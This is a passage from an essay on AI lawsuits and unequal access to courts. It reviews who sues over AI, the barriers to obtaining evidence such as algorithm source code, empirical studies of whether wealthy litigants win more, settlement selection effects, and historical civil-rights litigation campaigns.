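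Intellectual property came up in 81 of the 138 opinions in companies' suits but only 41 of the 150 in individuals' suits. Individuals relied more often on consumer protection law (68 opinions) than on intellectual property law, and about as often on privacy law (42). Many of their suits used one of two statutes that set damages in advance. An Illinois law on face scans and fingerprints lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation, and a federal law on automated calls allows $500 per call. A class action can combine enough of these claims that a lawyer will take the case. These laws are probably why many of the individuals were able to get to court.

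The researchers counted who sued but not who won. Their "individual" category includes the comedian Sarah Silverman as well as someone who got an unwanted call, so it doesn't show who was poor. The count includes a suit once for each ruling and omits suits that settle before a judge writes anything. It also omits state courts and federal opinions that mention only an "algorithm". An AI model sorted most of the opinions, though it mostly agreed with human reviewers on a sample of 50.

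Yu and colleagues also compared the opinions with about 990 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm or nearly did. Discrimination was the subject of about 15% of the incidents (147) but only about 6% of the opinions (22 of 342). Intellectual property was the subject of 135 opinions, while the closest incident category had two entries.

The intellectual property gap is weak evidence of how much harm copying does, because the incident categories don't include copyright. Quietly copying books to train an AI also isn't the kind of event people report to such a database. The discrimination gap is harder to explain. The researchers suggest that plaintiffs often have to prove an intent to discriminate. That is true of constitutional claims, but federal employment law also covers unintended effects, and Mobley is suing on that basis. Two other obstacles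 probably matter at least as much: rejected applicants seldom know software was involved, and they have usually lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Some harms have no matching legal claim. The database listed 84 incidents of disinformation, surveillance and mass influence, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. A voter misled by a fake video usually has nobody to sue and no loss that a court would recognize.

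### Getting the evidence

People who do get into court may be unable to prove their case. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in AI disputes. A judge wants a good reason before ordering a company to provide access to its system, but the other side often can't give one without seeing the system first.

The researchers' clearest numbers come from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. The defense asked for the program's source code in 24 cases, and the courts refused in 21. States use different legal tests for scientific evidence, but the researchers found that courts mostly refused under every test, including in 12 of 13 cases under the most common one.

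In one of these cases, a California court reasoned in 2015 that patents and published articles already explained the method. But readers can't find a mistake in the code from an article about the method. Much of the published research also came from people with a stake in TrueAllele. A New Jersey court found in 2021 that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support.

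The three courts that ordered disclosure did so fairly recently. In each case, the defense could point to errors that outsiders had found in similar software. New Jersey lawyers, for example, pointed to errors in the DNA program used in New York.

The 21 refusals don't show what will happen in civil suits over AI, because they came in criminal cases where the company that owned the code was not a party. Civil plaintiffs have broader rights to evidence, and the publishers suing OpenAI got 20 million chats. Cen and colleagues picked most of their other cases from a casebook, the news and their own knowledge, so those cases show which arguments companies use but not how often they work.

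In one of those other cases, ordinary families won such a dispute. Relatives of elderly patients say the insurer UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth replies that doctors made the decisions and the program was only a guide, much as Workday says that employers make theirs. In 2025 the company asked the judge to limit the first stage of evidence to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases. The judge refused, partly because the families might then have had to go through the process twice. But the families are suing as a proposed class, and their lawyers can spread the cost over many patients.

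### Who wins on appeal

No one has yet measured how wealth affects the outcomes of AI suits, but researchers have long compared strong and weak parties in other disputes. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) tested Marc Galanter's prediction that wealthy, frequent litigants would win more often. They randomly sampled 5,904 opinions from the highest courts of 16 states, using every fifth year from 1870 to 1970.

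Raw win rates would have been misleading because these courts upheld about 60% of the decisions they reviewed, so a party that mostly defended rulings it had already won would look successful. The researchers therefore used net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that a party wins minus the share its opponents win when they appeal against it. If landlords win 45% of their appeals against tenants and tenants win 35% of theirs against landlords, landlords have a net advantage of 10 points.

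Overall, stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs, a gap of only 5.2 points. The gap was 9.3 points in cases where landlords, creditors and employers faced tenants, debtors and workers.

The gap was wider in the federal appeals courts. Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, sampled published decisions from 1925 to 1988. Individuals won 26.1% of their appeals, businesses 30.8% and the federal government 51.3%. The table gives net advantage in percentage points and includes Supreme Court figures from an earlier study that Songer and colleagues summarize.

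| Type of party | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Federal appeals courts, 1925–1988 | US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Not measured | +25.6 | +35.9 |
| State government | +11.8, with large cities | +15.6, with all local government | +11.2 |
| Large businesses | +6.4 | Not separated | −19.3 |
| Other businesses | +3.1, all business organizations | −2.8, all businesses | −11.9 |
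| Individuals | −1.5 | −12.6 | −17.4 |

Governments had by far the most consistent advantage. The evidence that private wealth helps litigants is much weaker. When businesses faced individuals, businesses came out ahead by 1.8 points in the state courts and 6.3 in the federal appeals courts. Most AI suits are between individuals and companies or between companies, so these figures are more relevant than those for governments.

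In the federal courts, businesses led individuals by 33.6 points from 1937 to 1945 but trailed them by 6.4 points in the 1960s. An earlier study, by Songer and Sheehan (1992), put businesses nearly 20 points ahead of individuals, based on each group's record against all opponents. That study included unpublished decisions but covered only one year and three of the twelve regional circuits.

In the Supreme Court, large businesses did slightly worse than individuals. Sheehan and colleagues (1992), in *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, found that success there didn't consistently follow wealth or experience. It depended more on the justices' ideology, with poor litigants doing better before liberal justices and businesses before conservative ones. Judges' views also matter more there than in other courts because the justices can choose their cases.

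In *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, Brace and Hall examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996 and found that a court's circumstances strongly influenced how weaker parties fared.

These studies share a weakness because opinions rarely mention how much money anyone has. The researchers had to assume that a landlord was richer than a tenant and that a company was in court more often than a person. Lempert, who doubted that repeat play matters by itself, offered a simpler explanation for the governments' success. Government lawyers have more cases than they can appeal and earn the same salary either way, so they drop the weak ones, while private lawyers may earn a fee even on a hopeless appeal.

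Better lawyers probably explain part of richer litigants' advantage. Szmer, Songer and colleagues, in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, combined case data with interviews of more than 60 federal appeals judges. They found that frequent litigants hire better lawyers, which adds to their success regardless of the judges' politics. Less frequent litigants can reduce this disadvantage with money or with free lawyers like Stephen Thaler's.

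### Why win rates can mislead

The cases that reach a judge are not a random sample of disputes. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why this could lead plaintiffs to win about half of those cases, almost regardless of the legal standard.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $20,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to gain $80,000 − $20,000 = $60,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects to spend $80,000 + $20,000 = $100,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a trial. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance is more than 40 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

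Experienced lawyers rarely disagree much about a claim that is clearly strong or clearly hopeless, but they might disagree about a close one. The cases that reach judgment are therefore mostly close, and each side wins roughly half of the close ones.

A change in the law might then not change win rates. Suppose a legislature makes it much easier for tenants to recover their deposits. Landlords start paying claims they would once have fought, and tenants bring some that they would have dropped. Tenants as a group are better off, but the few whose cases reach a judge may still win about half of them.

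The prediction depends on both sides having the same amount at stake. Priest and Klein recognized that a party with more to lose will settle its riskier cases, and so will win more of those that remain. A company that wins 90% of its cases that reach judgment may have the law on its side, or it may have settled with everyone who had a strong claim.

Appeals also complicate the prediction. A losing party with a lot at stake may appeal with a 20% chance of winning, and a convicted prisoner with a free lawyer may appeal with a much smaller chance. This helps explain why appeals courts uphold far more than half of the decisions they review.

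Wheeler and colleagues knew of this problem and listed it among the reasons to expect no difference between strong and weak parties. Because of it, the 5.2-point gap they found can't be read as the size of the advantage. The real advantage could be larger if tenants with good cases often couldn't afford to appeal, or smaller if landlords chose their appeals more carefully.

The same caution applies to figures about AI. The families suing UnitedHealth say nH Predict was wrong about 90% of the time, based on how often patients won when they appealed a denial. But they also say only 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had the clearest grounds, or relatives who could help, so the error rate for everyone else is unknown, though it could still be very high.

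### Workers' settlements and employers' precedents

Win rates also don't measure what each side wins. Catherine Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, studied court opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a 1993 federal law that lets many workers take up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave. She argued that workers could do well in their own disputes while the published law became less favorable to them, which she called "losing by winning".

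When an employer asks for summary judgment and the judge grants it, she usually explains in writing why the worker has no claim. The worker can appeal, and if the appeals court agrees with the judge, its ruling binds other courts. If the judge refuses, the employer normally can't appeal yet and has a strong reason to settle. If they settle, the worker gets paid, but no court holds that the employer broke the law.

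Suppose 100 workers sue over denied leave (the numbers here are invented). Judges rule for the employer in 30 cases and write an opinion in each. They let the other 70 continue but write an opinion in only 20 of those. Employers settle 60 of the 70. The other ten go to trial before juries, which give no reasons, and workers win five. Workers have collected money in 65 of the 100 cases, but a lawyer who reads the 50 published opinions will see that employers won 30 of them and may turn the next worker away.

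Lempert thought this was an important finding but saw gaps in the evidence. Albiston's data did not show whether the winning employers were often in court over family leave, or whether they planned the effect. Any defendant's lawyer may routinely ask for summary judgment. The precedents might also have changed nothing if they only put in writing what lawyers already understood about the statute.

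The early AI suits don't fit Albiston's pattern very well, because judges have written long opinions when they let cases continue. Garcia settled, but the next family can still cite Judge Conway's reasoning. Judges tend to explain their decisions when a question is new. As questions about AI become routine, they may write less when they let a case continue, and the published law could then start to favor defendants as Albiston described.

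### What lasting organization can do

Epp, who argued that individuals can gain ground by organizing, cites research on claims before government agencies which found that an experienced representative, lawyer or not, greatly improved people's chances. He also notes that the very poor still gain little from courts. Most of those who have gained lack wealth but can join a group or find a lawyer.

In his 1998 book *The Rights Revolution*, Epp compared the United States, Britain, Canada and India. He argued that courts expanded individual rights steadily only where people had advocacy groups, willing lawyers and money that would last through many cases. He thought a written list of rights and sympathetic judges were not enough. India's constitution listed many rights and some of its judges were very bold, but it had few organizations that could keep bringing cases, and the results were more limited.

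The best-known American example is the campaign against segregated schools by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Around 1930 the Garland Fund, a foundation, promised it $100,000 for lawsuits but never delivered most of the money. Charles Hamilton Houston, who took over the legal work in the mid-1930s, began with law schools and other graduate programs. At the time, the Supreme Court allowed states to segregate schools if they were "separate but equal". Many southern states had a law school for white students and none for Black students, so they could hardly claim equality. The suits also involved few students, so a judge could rule for the plaintiffs without changing every school in the state.

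Lloyd Gaines won his case in the Supreme Court in 1938, after the University of Missouri's law school rejected him because he was Black. He disappeared a few months later and never attended. The NAACP could no longer pursue his claim, but it could use the precedent for other students.

In 1950 the NAACP won a Supreme Court ruling for Heman Sweatt, for whom Texas had hurriedly set up a separate law school. The justices found that the new school could not match the University of Texas in things that are hard to measure, such as reputation and contact with future colleagues. That reasoning applied to almost any separate school. Thurgood Marshall, who had succeeded Houston, then asked the Court to reject segregation in public schools altogether, and it did in Brown v. Board of Education (1954).

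The NAACP's campaign resembled what Galanter expected of car manufacturers and insurance companies. The NAACP chose plaintiffs with good facts, brought the easier cases first and kept going until it had a ruling, because it wanted a rule more than money. The campaign was less orderly than this summary suggests, since the lawyers also had to wait for funds and for families willing to sue.

Those families took serious risks. Harry Briggs, a gas station attendant whose name headed the South Carolina case, lost his job, and so did his wife. Derrick Bell, a law professor who had worked on the NAACP's cases, argued in 1976 that its lawyers kept demanding racial balance when many Black parents would have preferred better schools for their children. After Brown, many districts closed Black schools and dismissed their teachers. A group that sues for people without money can also make a rule that harms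 some of them, though it is much more likely than a company to share their aims.

### After the ruling

In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg questioned how much even *Brown v. Board of Education* accomplished. He argued that courts can rarely change society alone because they have no budget or police force to enforce their rulings and depend on other officials to carry them out. Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1.2% of Black children in the South went to school with white children.

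Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the federal government sue school districts and withhold money from those that segregated. The next year it greatly increased federal funding for schools. By the early 1970s, about 91% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. Rosenberg concluded that Congress and federal officials had achieved the desegregation that the Supreme Court could not.

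The timing is strong evidence that the ruling was not enough, but weaker evidence that it was unnecessary, because much of the increase came after the Supreme Court rejected token plans in 1968 and told districts to integrate immediately, and because federal officials relied on standards that judges had set. Lawsuits can also help people who lose them. Michael McCann, whose work Epp cites, studied campaigns for equal pay between jobs done mainly by women and jobs done mainly by men. He found that the suits helped women organize and bargain even when judges ruled against them.

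Rosenberg's argument applies more to some AI rulings than to others. A judgment that orders one company to pay authors needs little outside help, because the court can seize the money. A ruling that hiring software must treat older applicants fairly would be more like Brown, because Workday's thousands of customers set up the software themselves and someone would have to check what they did.

People who challenge AI outside the courts have the same difficulty. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system, through protests, complaints or lawsuits. Success was often partial or reversible, even though the researchers chose well-documented cases, which probably makes success look more common than it is. They advise campaigners to treat the period after a victory as a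 separate stage that needs its own pressure. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, for breaking privacy law, but it has not complied and has no offices or assets in the European Union for them to seize.
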